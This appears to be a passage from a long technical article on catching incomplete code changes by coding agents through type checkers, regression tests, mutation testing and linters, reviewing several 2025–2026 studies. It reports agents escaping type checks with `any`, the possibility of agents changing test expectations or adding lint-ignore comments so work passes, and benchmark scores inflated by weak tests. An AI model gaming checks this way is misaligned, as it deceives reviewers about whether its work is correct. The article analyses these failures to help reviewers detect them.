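| Effect on success | No meaningful change | From about 80% to 84% |

Tests decided whether each attempt succeeded. On the internal benchmark, agents with the checker also took fewer steps, explored less and generally finished faster.

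On the public benchmark, the errors distracted the agents, which neglected the task to repair imports, missing attributes and mismatched signatures in neighbouring code. Claude tended to fix whatever errors it saw, so irrelevant ones easily drew it away from the task. GPT concentrated on its goal and dealt with the errors only when extra mechanisms made it do so.

An increase from 80% to 84% would remove about a fifth of the failures, but the talk doesn't include the number of tasks, the number of repeats or the margin of error. With 100 independent attempts in each condition, the margin of error on this difference would be almost 11 points either way. Distinguishing a 4-point difference from chance would take about 700 attempts in each condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same tasks.

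The contrast between the benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because they used different checkers and models as well as different annotations. The team says it wants to repeat the experiment on well-annotated public projects. It develops both checkers it tested, so it has an interest in the result, though it also published the finding of no benefit.

The experiment also doesn't measure missed updates. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified involve changing a single file, and the team says the tasks have little to do with type checking. A benchmark whose tasks involve changing interfaces with many callers would be a fairer test of what type checkers do best.

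### When to show the agent its errors

The Pyrefly team found that the timing and form of the type checker's feedback mattered at least as much as the feedback itself. Running the checker after every edit and sending the results in a separate message worked best. Even a report of zero errors helped, because it kept agents from repeatedly examining finished work. When the checker ran only once, at the end of the task, the agents never went back to fix anything.

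The team used its own simple agent for these tests, so a commercial harness may behave differently. The PyCon DE talk recommends setting up Claude Code with a *hook*, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. The hook runs Pyrefly whenever Claude is about to finish and passes any errors back to it. This differs from an end-of-task check that the agent can ignore, but the talk gives no measurements.

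The talk also describes a less forceful option, a skill for running the checker. Claude seldom followed the skill until the speaker repeated the instruction in the project's general guidance file. Getting errors from a language server worked less well than running a command. The language server used more of the model's context, and its errors could arrive late or in parts, so Claude might act on an incomplete list.

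Filtering can reduce the distraction. *openJiuwen* (2026), a system for long coding tasks, ranks the errors after each change, removes duplicates and limits how many it shows per file and in total. A limit suits an agent fixing one line, but after a change that affects 47 call sites, it could hide some of them. Pyrefly has a command that adds ignore comments to all existing errors, so that only new ones appear. This avoids cutting off the list of new errors, although an ignore comment can still hide a new mistake on the same line.

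### The case against type checking

In August 2025, Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, published a sceptical account titled *In Support Of Shitty Types*. He describes agents that write code with type annotations, get it running, and only then run the type checker. They then find earlier mistakes, start fixing them, and sometimes loop without making progress. His own tests went worse when agents used type checking as they worked. Checking after every edit didn't solve the problem, because the output took up even more of the model's context.

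Complicated types made this worse. The models guessed at the meaning of the type definitions in TanStack Router, a JavaScript library, and tried changes that didn't help. In Python, agents struggled with errors from checkers other than mypy. Agents did much better with Go, which has simple, strictly enforced types.

Ronacher and the Pyrefly team agree that checking late works poorly, but they disagree about checking after each edit. On that question, the Pyrefly results deserve more weight because they are newer and come from a planned comparison. Ronacher's post gives no figures and discusses models that are more than a year old.

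Yusuke Endoh, one of the developers of the Ruby language, measured the cost of types directly. For Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, the task was a small version of Git, the program that records a project's history. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote it from nothing and then added more commands. Endoh ran both steps 20 times in each of 15 set-ups, which makes 600 runs. Three pairs of set-ups compare a language with a typed version of itself:

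| Set-up | Time for both steps | Cost | Rounds with the model | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.6 s | $0.38 | 13.1 | 235 |
| Python with mypy | 125.3 s | $0.57 | 21.4 | 326 |
| Ruby | 73.1 s | $0.36 | 13.0 | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep, a type checker | 186.6 s | $0.84 | 37.4 | 304 |
| JavaScript | 81.1 s | $0.39 | 13.2 | 248 |
| TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript | 133.0 s | $0.62 | 23.5 | 310 |

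The typed versions took between 1.6 and 2.6 times as long and cost between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much. Types weren't the only influence, since Go and Java, which require types, were cheaper than Perl, Lua and Scheme, which don't. Endoh suggests that models are more familiar with some languages than others.

All six set-ups in the table passed every run, so the comparison could show a drawback of types but not a benefit. The tests were also weak, since one looked for the program in the wrong place and two could pass regardless of the value they were supposed to check.

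The experiment has little bearing on missed updates, because the agent wrote every annotation itself, in a program of a few hundred lines that it had just created. In an established project, the annotations already exist and the agent hasn't read most of the callers. Endoh acknowledges a possible bias towards Ruby and that types may be worthwhile in larger programs. In the second step, which extended existing code, the extra time fell for TypeScript (from 94% to 40%) and Ruby with Steep (from 216% to 104%), but rose slightly for Python with mypy (from 60% to 74%).

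In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) tried to separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the task. Five models attempted the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. With one exception, success rates differed little between languages. The models produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as much output when working in OCaml as in Python on the same problem, and they repeatedly wrote OCaml that didn't compile.

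Java is a better guide to how types affect the amount of output, because models are trained on about as much Java as Python. Qwen3.6 produced 21% more output in Java than in Python, and GLM-5.2 produced 34% more, but Gemma 4 showed no clear difference. These tasks also involved writing new, small programs.

A little evidence comes from maintaining a real system. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examined a company's codebase over two periods, one when agents used Claude Opus and one when they used a weaker local model. The table shows what share of the commits were fixes.

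| Main language of the commit | With Claude Opus | With the local model |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 41.7% | 63.3% |
| Python | 48.4% | 86.8% |

The paper's explanation is that TypeScript's compiler exposed some of the weaker model's mistakes while the agent was still working, so they didn't need separate repairs later. This fits the figures, but the two languages probably served different parts of the system, and the work may have changed between the periods. With Claude Opus, the gap between the languages is small enough to be chance, given only 48 TypeScript commits and 95 Python ones.

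### Agents that switch the check off

An agent can also remove a type error by turning off type checking for a value. The type `any` does this in TypeScript, much like `Any` in Python. *Parsing*, a post by the Guardian's engineers, calls `any` an escape hatch from static analysis. If the agent declares a price as `any`, the checker accepts every later use of that price, including uses that a future change will break.

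*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript's types and taken from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for the human ones. Agents also more often used other constructs that bypass type checks, such as the non-null assertion, an exclamation mark that tells the compiler a value can't be absent.

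The ninefold ratio makes the difference sound more uniform than it was. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread:

0.32 = (2.16 − 0.24) ÷ spread, so the spread is about 6

A spread of 6 around such low averages suggests that most pull requests added `any` rarely or never, and that a few added it many times. Agents also removed `any` from existing code. GitHub's Copilot removed more uses than it added, while Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed.

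The two groups of pull requests differ in more than who wrote them:

- **Projects.** *AgenTag* (2026) notes that AIDev takes its human pull requests from projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), while the agents' come from projects with more than 100. More popular projects may have stricter rules against `any`.
- **Selection.** Lee and colleagues used keywords, including "any" itself, and then GPT-4o to find relevant pull requests. They kept 1.6% of the agents' and 5.3% of the human ones, so the filter may have picked out different kinds of work.
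- **Missing data.** AIDev supplies the code changes for agents' pull requests but not for human ones, which researchers must download separately. Lee and colleagues don't describe doing so. If some human changes were missing, the human count would be too low.
- **Age.** According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and about two-thirds of those in the collection came from OpenAI's Codex.

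The size of the changes is a less likely explanation. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents and people differed only slightly in the number of lines they changed across AIDev, though this may not hold for the pull requests that Lee and colleagues selected.

Comparing agents with matched human contributors can change the results considerably. *Not All Agents Are Equal* made this comparison and found that none of its five agents created more maintenance work per line than people did. It doesn't examine `any` separately, so it can't show whether agents overuse it.

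Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, and suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of the human ones, leaving 72% of the human ones undecided. Of the pull requests that were decided, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones.

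The study doesn't establish why agents add `any`, since it examined finished code and not how the agents wrote it. A reviewer can still find these escapes easily because they appear in the patch. In Python, reviewers can look for new uses of `Any`, new `# type: ignore` comments and calls to `cast`, which overrides the type the checker inferred. mypy can report explicit uses of `Any`, as well as `# type: ignore` comments that no longer suppress an error or don't specify which error they suppress.

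## Choosing and running tests that expose broken dependents

A type checker accepts the shop's tax calculation after the switch to cents because amounts in either unit are numbers. A test runs the calculation with particular values, so it can show that the tax is now a hundred times too high.

Tests often catch mistakes in code that compiles. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write small changes to projects in C, a language whose compiler checks types. Where the researchers could run the project's test suite, 13% to 28% of the changes failed it, depending on the model. Partial fixes were among the main causes. The models were small or old, and each had only one attempt, without an agent's loop for checking and revising its work.

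### What a test needs to reveal a missed update

A test reveals a missed update only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The test runs the dependent place.
2. With the test's inputs, the outdated code gives a different result from correct code.
3. An assertion checks that result. An assertion is a statement that makes the test fail if a condition is false.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent missed an update in code that no test ran. The task was to change the output format of `escape`, a function in the web framework Django that makes text safe to put in a web page. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses into links and has to reverse the escaping first. The developers updated both functions, but the agent Trae updated only `escape`. Its patch passed because the tests checked only the output of `escape`.

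A test can also run the outdated code and get the right answer. In the shop, free shipping now starts at 50 cents. A test that checks whether an $80 order ships free still passes, because 8,000 is above 50. A test that expects a $20 order to be charged for shipping would fail, because 2,000 is also above 50.

Stand-in objects, often called mocks, cause a less obvious version of this problem. Programmers use them to test one piece of code without running the code it depends on. This test of the tax code replaces `get_price` with a stand-in that returns the price of a jar of jam in dollars:

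```python
def test_tax(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr("tax.get_price", lambda item: 5.00)
    assert tax(jam, rate=0.10) == 0.50
```

After the switch, the real `get_price` returns 500 and the tax code returns 50. The test still passes because the stand-in supplies the old format. If the test used the real function, it would fail. Every stand-in for a changed function is therefore also a dependent, and a text search for the function's name will usually find it.

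Tests missed a similar problem in a Django task, where the code passes a database password to another program that accepts it only as text. The tests used a stand-in for that program and tried only passwords that were already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed these tests without converting the password to text.

A test can also miss a broken dependent because its assertion checks too little. If a test of the shop's monthly report checks only that the report has twelve rows, it will still pass when revenue is a hundred times too high. In another Django task, a function had to return page objects instead of plain lists. The test converted the result to a list before checking its contents, so returning a plain list would not make it fail.

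Li and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They made slightly wrong versions of the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified and ran the benchmark's tests on them. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one wrong version passed. The researchers then examined 77 of those tasks to find out why:

| Why a wrong version passed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests tried too few kinds of input | 43 |
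| The tests skipped part of the changed code | 15 |
| The assertions were too weak | 13 |
| The test's surroundings were simpler than real use | 6 |

A language model screened out versions that behaved the same as the original fix, but it may have missed some, so the 77% could be slightly too high. Still, the most common gap in the table was in the inputs, which suggests that running the right code is often not enough.

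### Regression test selection

Running the entire test suite after a change avoids guessing which tests matter, but in a large project it can take too long to do after every edit. *Regression test selection* means choosing the existing tests that a change could affect. A selection tool works out which files or functions each test depends on, then picks the tests that depend on the changed code.

The tool can read the dependencies from the source code or record them while the tests run. Recording works better for the shop's loyalty plugin, because a recording of the plugin's test would include the price function.

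SWE-bench shows that running too few tests can miss faulty patches. The benchmark judges a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all the projects' test files on 877 passing patches from three early agents. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed.

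In one of them, an agent changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the encoded data no longer worked with the existing decoding function. A test of that function failed, but the benchmark didn't run the file it was in.

An agent can also use a selection of a project's existing tests while it works, as in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025). On one Django task in the paper, agents with and without the selected tests first made the same wrong fix, which repaired multi-level relations between database tables but broke single-level ones. The agent without the selected tests spent 63 steps running the one test that the bug report mentioned and writing its own debugging scripts.

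### How TDAD chooses tests for an agent

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, adapt test selection to coding agents. Their tool is for Python projects and works as follows:

1. It reads every Python file and builds a dependency graph of files, functions, classes and tests.
2. It links tests to the code they probably exercise, mainly by name. For example, it links `test_prices.py` to `prices.py`. If several files match, it prefers the one in the nearest folder.
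3. It finds the tests connected to a changed file and scores each connection.
4. It writes a text file that lists the tests at risk for each source file. A 20-line set of instructions tells the agent to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

The score combines the kind of connection with how reliable the link is:

score = 0.7 × weight of the connection + 0.3 × confidence in the link

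| How the test is connected to the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| It depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| It reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| It imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If a test has several connections, TDAD keeps the highest score. By default it selects at most 50 tests.

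This ranking is not ideal for finding missed updates. In the shop, a direct test of `get_price` scores 0.965, but it can't reveal outdated tax code because it doesn't run that code. A test of the tax code reaches `get_price` through one call and scores only 0.658 for that connection. If a widely used function had more than 50 direct tests, the limit could exclude the tests of its callers. TDAD also reads dependencies from the source code, so it would probably miss the plugin's test.

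### TDAD's results depend on a few tasks

Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B compressed to run on consumer hardware. They compared three setups: the model's normal prompt, that prompt with added instructions to write tests before the code, and those instructions plus TDAD.

| | Normal prompt | Write tests first | With TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
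| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass tests that failed | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of those tests that failed | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches with any regression | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The researchers emphasise that the number of failing tests fell from 562 to 155, a 72% reduction. They also conclude that telling an agent to write tests first, without naming the tests at risk, does more harm than good.

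But the share of patches that broke something did not fall. It was 26 of 86 with the normal prompt and 25 of 74 with TDAD (33.8%, though the paper gives 33.3%). The number of tasks with no patch, and so no chance of breaking a test, rose from 14 to 26.

Nearly all of the reduction comes from two tasks in Astropy, an astronomy library:

- Total reduction: 562 − 155 = 407 failures
- astropy-13977: 322 − 12 = 310
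- astropy-8872: 80 − 0 = 80, because the agent with TDAD produced no patch
- These two tasks together: 310 + 80 = 390, or 96% of the total
- The other 98 tasks: 407 − 390 = 17

In both tasks, the patch from the normal prompt had failed every pass-to-pass test. A patch that fails them all probably contains a basic mistake, such as one that stops the program from loading. Counting that one mistake as hundreds of regressions gives it great weight.

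The result for writing tests first has the same weakness. Three Django patches broke all of their pass-to-pass tests, adding 603 failures. On the same three tasks with the normal prompt, the agent broke four tests in one and produced no patch for the other two.

The paper lists five tasks with severe regressions, which include all of those above. Without them, the three rates are almost the same:

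| | Normal prompt | Write tests first | With TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among remaining tests | 156 of 8,491 | 112 of 7,035 | 143 of 8,214 |
| Share that failed | 1.84% | 1.59% | 1.74% |

The headline result depends on five of the 100 tasks, but removing these extreme cases after seeing the results doesn't give a fair estimate of the effect either, since preventing a disastrous patch is useful. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the sample is small.

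The trial also produced no patch, in any set-up, that both fixed the reported problem and broke an existing test. This is the failure that would most easily mislead a reviewer, and BOBA-Bench showed that stronger agents do produce such patches.

The researchers suggest that the agent produced fewer patches because the list of tests made it cautious. In a second trial, with a different model and harness, TDAD had the opposite effect. The number of tasks without a patch fell from 15 of 25 to 8, and the number solved rose from 6 to 8. The agent caused no regressions with or without TDAD, so this trial couldn't show whether TDAD prevents them.

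Running the tests of dependent code remains sensible, but these trials provide little evidence that TDAD's list makes agents break less.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

An agent's own tests are weaker evidence than existing ones, because the same mistake can be in both the code and the test. Suppose the shop stores vouchers in dollars, but the agent's code treats them as cents. The code subtracts a 5-dollar voucher from a price of 2,000 cents and gets 1,995. If the agent writes a test that expects 1,995, the test passes even though the correct price is 1,500 cents.

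A test's expected value should come from somewhere other than the new code. For example, a customer who uses a 5-dollar voucher on a 20-dollar item should pay 15 dollars, or 1,500 cents. To check behaviour that should stay the same, a reviewer can also run the old and new versions on the same orders and compare the amounts charged, allowing for the intended change in rounding.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a real mistake of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write a program that turned raw records into a report. One version added a number of employees to a total in dollars, and its tests confirmed the wrong total. Other tests produced the expected answer by running the same code again, so they could hardly fail. Both problems occurred even when the model was told to write the tests first. The experiment found no clear benefit from that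 instruction, although it was small and relied on another model to judge quality.

An agent's test files may also contain few checks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the agents' test files contained fewer assertions than statements that print values. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but it doesn't make a test fail when the value is wrong.

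The researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Writing more tests is therefore not by itself a sign of a better patch. The researchers didn't discourage running existing tests, so the study provides little evidence about their value.

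Agents are also unlikely to test for a problem they haven't thought of. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 212 real changes, each of which introduced a defect that developers later repaired. In one, developers of the testing tool pytest changed how it recognises an isolated Python installation. The new method looked for a marker file that was missing from installations made by the package manager conda, so pytest began collecting tests from installed packages.

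Eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of attempts on average, but they also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to the models, the average success rate was 91.2%. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, because it includes only defects that human developers had missed.

### Measuring a test suite by planting faults

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The tool then restores the code and tries another change. The result is a score:

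mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants planted

This simplified version of the shop's shipping code takes an order total in cents. It charges 499 cents for shipping unless the total is at least 5,000:

```python
def shipping(total: int) -> int:
    return 0 if total >= 5000 else 499
```

Suppose a test suite starts with one test, which checks that an order of 8,000 cents ships free. A programmer then adds a test that an order of 2,000 cents costs 499 cents to ship, and then another that an order of exactly 5,000 cents ships free.

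| Planted fault | With the 8,000 test | After adding 2,000 | After adding 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5000` becomes `50` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `0` becomes `1` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `499` becomes `0` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Mutation score | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

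The first fault is the missed update from the shop, because 50 was the limit in dollars. A reviewer can do the same without a special tool by undoing one of the agent's updates to dependent code and rerunning the tests, as Goel and colleagues did in their study of over-editing. If all the tests pass, they would not have revealed the problem if the agent had missed that update.

*Coverage*, the share of code that the tests run, would not show the difference between these suites, because the first test already runs every line of the function. In the Thoughtworks experiment, the agents' tests for one task covered 99% to 100% of the code but had mutation scores of 77% to 90%.

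An agent's test can miss even a very large fault. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks agents' tests of an email-processing function by replacing the function's entire body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 chose a case in which every message had already been read. The correct function also returns 0 and changes nothing in that case, so all the assertions passed on the broken version. Unread messages would have exposed the fault, because the correct function marks them as read.

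Yu and colleagues compared the two ways of improving tests. They had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and counted the tasks in which these tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the count from 190 to 198. Adding tests aimed at plausible mutants raised it to 251.

The choice of mutants affects what a mutation score means. When Li and colleagues made mutants with 32 simple rules, such as changing `>=` to `>`, wrong versions passed the tests in only 50 tasks. When a language model wrote the mutants, wrong versions passed in 380 tasks. A suite can therefore catch most simple faults and still miss mistakes that a programmer or agent might make.

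Mutation testing can also be slow, since each mutant needs another test run. Some mutants don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them and someone has to exclude them from the score. The score covers only the code that the tool changes, so a perfect score for `get_price` doesn't measure how good the tests of the tax code are.

### Tests as judges of coding agents

Most success rates in this field depend on tests, so weak tests inflate them. Wang and colleagues ran the full test suites and also had a language model write tests that would pass on either the agent's patch or the developers' fix, but not both. They found such tests for 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark.

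A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Eleven of the incorrect patches broke other behaviour, and six fixed only part of the problem. Overall, they estimate that incorrect patches raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. Li and colleagues overstate the finding by citing the 29.6% as the share of patches that are incorrect.

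More recent attempts to strengthen the tests give different estimates for the same agents:

| Agent | Score with original tests | With tests from Li and colleagues | With tests from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

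The lower figures may partly reflect tests that are too strict. Yu and colleagues found tests tied to details of the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected or removed them before calculating these scores. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the 53 are tasks with faulty tests, not correct patches that the tests rejected. Li and colleagues checked 66 of the patches that their tests rejected and found all 66 invalid, which makes their smaller reductions easier to trust.

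Of those 66 patches, 27 passed the tests of a single function but failed tests that followed a result through several dependent pieces of code. The patch that left `urlize` unchanged was one of them. The 27 failures give some indication of how often single-function tests fail to catch missed updates, though not all 27 were necessarily missed updates.

A change that passes its tests may also still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pull requests by agents, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR estimates that the maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that passed.

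That estimate adjusts for how strict the maintainers were. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR counts a model's acceptance rate of 34% as 50%. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style, so the finding doesn't mean that half of the passing changes were wrong. The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

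Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

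For example, the tests for one Pylint task imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. OpenAI audited only a selection of difficult tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a later audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests so limited that incomplete fixes can pass.

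A test that fails after a code change may therefore be out of date, or it may have exposed a real mistake. In the shop, a test that checks for a `get_price` result of 3.34 is out of date, but the failure of a test that checks whether a 5-dollar voucher takes off 5 dollars reveals a real mistake. An agent can make either test pass by changing the expected value, so a reviewer should read the agent's edits to existing tests as carefully as its edits to the program.

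## What linters and project-specific rules add

A test checks only the code it runs, and mypy by default skips functions without annotations. A linter checks untested and unannotated code too, so it can find signs of an unfinished change in places the other two miss, such as the shop's monthly report script.

### How a linter works

Suppose an agent renames an input of the shop's tax function from `rate` to `tax_rate`, but edits only the line that declares it:

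```python
# tax.py
from prices import Item, get_price

def tax(item: Item, tax_rate: float) -> float:
    return get_price(item) * rate
```

A linter such as Ruff, which checks Python, first parses the text into a tree. Here the tree contains a function with two inputs, and inside it a multiplication of a function call by a name. The linter also records where the file defines and uses each name. It then compares the tree and the names with its rules, and reports every match:

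```
tax.py:4:21: ARG001 Unused function argument: `tax_rate`
tax.py:5:30: F821 Undefined name `rate`
```

Each finding gives the file, line, column, rule code and a message. Ruff has more than 900 rules, but a project rarely uses them all, so a clean result covers only the rules that were enabled. In July 2026 Astral, the company that makes Ruff, raised the number of rules enabled by default from 59 to 413.

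### Checking one file or following imports

The tax test in the previous section calls `tax(jam, rate=0.10)`, so it breaks too. Ruff reports nothing for this call, because it doesn't check the call against the function's definition in `tax.py`. Pylint does, and reports an unexpected argument.

The same difference decides which linters notice an import of a function that no longer exists. Suppose the agent renames `get_price` to `get_price_cents` and leaves the original `tax.py` alone. Within that file, the import introduces the name `get_price` and the function uses it, so Ruff finds nothing wrong. Pylint looks inside `prices.py` and reports the error that Pylint's *no-name-in-module / E0611* describes:

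```
tax.py:2:0: E0611: No name 'get_price' in module 'prices' (no-name-in-module)
```

ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, needs a plugin to check that imported names exist. According to the plugin's documentation, its *import/named* rule compares the names a file imports with the names the other file exports. The plugin's recommended settings include the rule, but its TypeScript settings turn it off, presumably because TypeScript's compiler already makes the check.

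| Linter | What it checks names against | Does it report the import of a deleted function? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff | The same file | No |
| Pylint | The imported module as well | Yes |
| ESLint's own rules | The same file | No |
| ESLint with the import plugin | The other file's exports as well | Yes, if `import/named` is on |

Astral's *FAQ* says that Pylint infers more than Ruff, for example whether a call has the right number of arguments, and recommends running Ruff with a type checker. Ruff is limited to single files, but that may change. Astral's *Remove ImportMap (#11234)*, an older change to Ruff, deleted a component that Ruff never ended up using for cross-file analysis, and mentions new work on such analysis. In December 2025, Astral still listed linting that uses type information as a longer-term plan.

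Following imports has drawbacks. Pylint has to find every module, so it also reports packages that aren't installed on the machine, as Pylint's *import-error / E0401* explains. It can also look in the wrong place. A GitHub user reported that a project file named `collections.py` made Pylint reject a correct import from the standard Python module of that name. Pylint is also slow. One developer quoted in Astral's *Ruff* needed about 2.5 minutes to run it on 250,000 lines, compared with 0.4 seconds for Ruff.

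### Traces of an unfinished change

| Trace | How an unfinished change can leave it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | The agent renames a definition but not every use of it | The tax function still multiplies by `rate` |
| Unused import | The agent imports new code and never calls it | The monthly report imports `to_dollars` but still prints cents |
| Unused parameter | The agent extends a function's inputs but not its body | `get_price` accepts a `currency` and ignores it |
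| Unreachable code | The agent adds a new `return` above the old calculation | The old voucher code can no longer run |
| Call to a deprecated function | The agent moves some callers to the new function | The discount code still calls the old one |

Pylint has rules for all five, although for deprecated functions they mainly cover those in Python's standard library. Developers who deprecate a function in their own project usually have to add a marker or a rule.

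The undefined `xrange` in the CronTab case was a trace of the first kind, so a linter should have reported it before any test ran.

The easiest way to clear a linter finding sometimes leaves the mistake in place. For example, Ruff can delete unused imports automatically. In the monthly report, that would remove the only sign that someone meant to convert the figures, and the report would still be wrong. Before accepting such a deletion, a reviewer should ask what the import was for.

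Some linter warnings are also false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a Java class with a private field that the analysis tool SonarQube reported as unused. Deleting the field would have broken the program, because the Lombok library used it to generate a constructor at compile time and other code called that constructor. The researchers' agent judged 30.4% of 1,000 SonarQube warnings to be false alarms. In a manual check of 291 of the agent's verdicts, 91.8% were right.

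### Why a changed meaning leaves no trace

If `get_price` starts returning cents instead of dollars but keeps its name, the text of `tax.py` doesn't change, so a linter that checks each file separately reports the same findings for it as before. Pylint does read the new version of `prices.py`, but the function still exists and still takes one item, and the syntax tree doesn't record the unit.

The closest rule is `magic-value-comparison`, which both Pylint and Ruff offer. It reports comparisons with unexplained numbers, so it would flag the free-shipping threshold of 50. It would also have flagged the threshold before the switch, so the finding doesn't show whether the number is now wrong, but it could help someone list the places to inspect.

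### A rule for one migration

If the shop keeps `get_price` in dollars for outside code and adds `get_price_cents` beside it, a linter can forbid the old name everywhere else. Suppose outside partners reach `get_price` through `partner_api.py`. Ruff doesn't support custom rules, but its built-in rule `TID251` reports any name that a project bans:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

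[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"prices.get_price".msg = "Returns dollars. Use get_price_cents and check the unit."

[tool.ruff.lint.per-file-ignores]
"partner_api.py" = ["TID251"]
```

The last setting exempts the compatibility module. During the migration, the shop can also add every file that still uses dollars to the list of exemptions, and remove each one once someone has converted it. The list then also shows which files still need converting.

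The rule keeps later edits from undoing the migration. An agent that adds gift cards to the shop next month can't read the earlier conversation, as in BOBA-Bench, and may copy an old example that calls `get_price`. If the project runs Ruff on every change, the agent gets the message above.

The rule matches names, so it misses the loyalty plugin and any file that gets the function through a third module. It also can't check units. An agent can silence the rule with a comment such as `# ruff: ignore[TID251]` or by adding a file to the exemptions, so reviewers should check the patch for both.

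Other linters allow more customization. Pylint accepts plugins that add rules, and ESLint's import plugin can restrict which files the code in a given folder may import. A new rule in any linter needs a test. It should report the known callers in the code from before the migration and nothing in the finished code.

### How well agents write rules

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much the same test to measure whether agents can write rules themselves. Each of its 300 tasks starts from a real security flaw in an open-source project and the patch that fixed it. The agent has 50 minutes to write a rule for one of two analysis tools, Clang Static Analyzer for C and C++ or CodeQL for other languages. The rule must report the flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one. The researchers also checked for false alarms in other code, and Claude Opus 5 judged whether the rule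 captured the flaw and whether the agent had worked soundly.

The researchers tested seven models in three harnesses. On average, 78% of attempts produced a rule that compiled and 74% produced one that distinguished the two versions, but only 32% produced one that met every requirement. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode, reached 45%. A before-and-after test is therefore necessary but not enough, since more than half of the rules that passed it failed another requirement.

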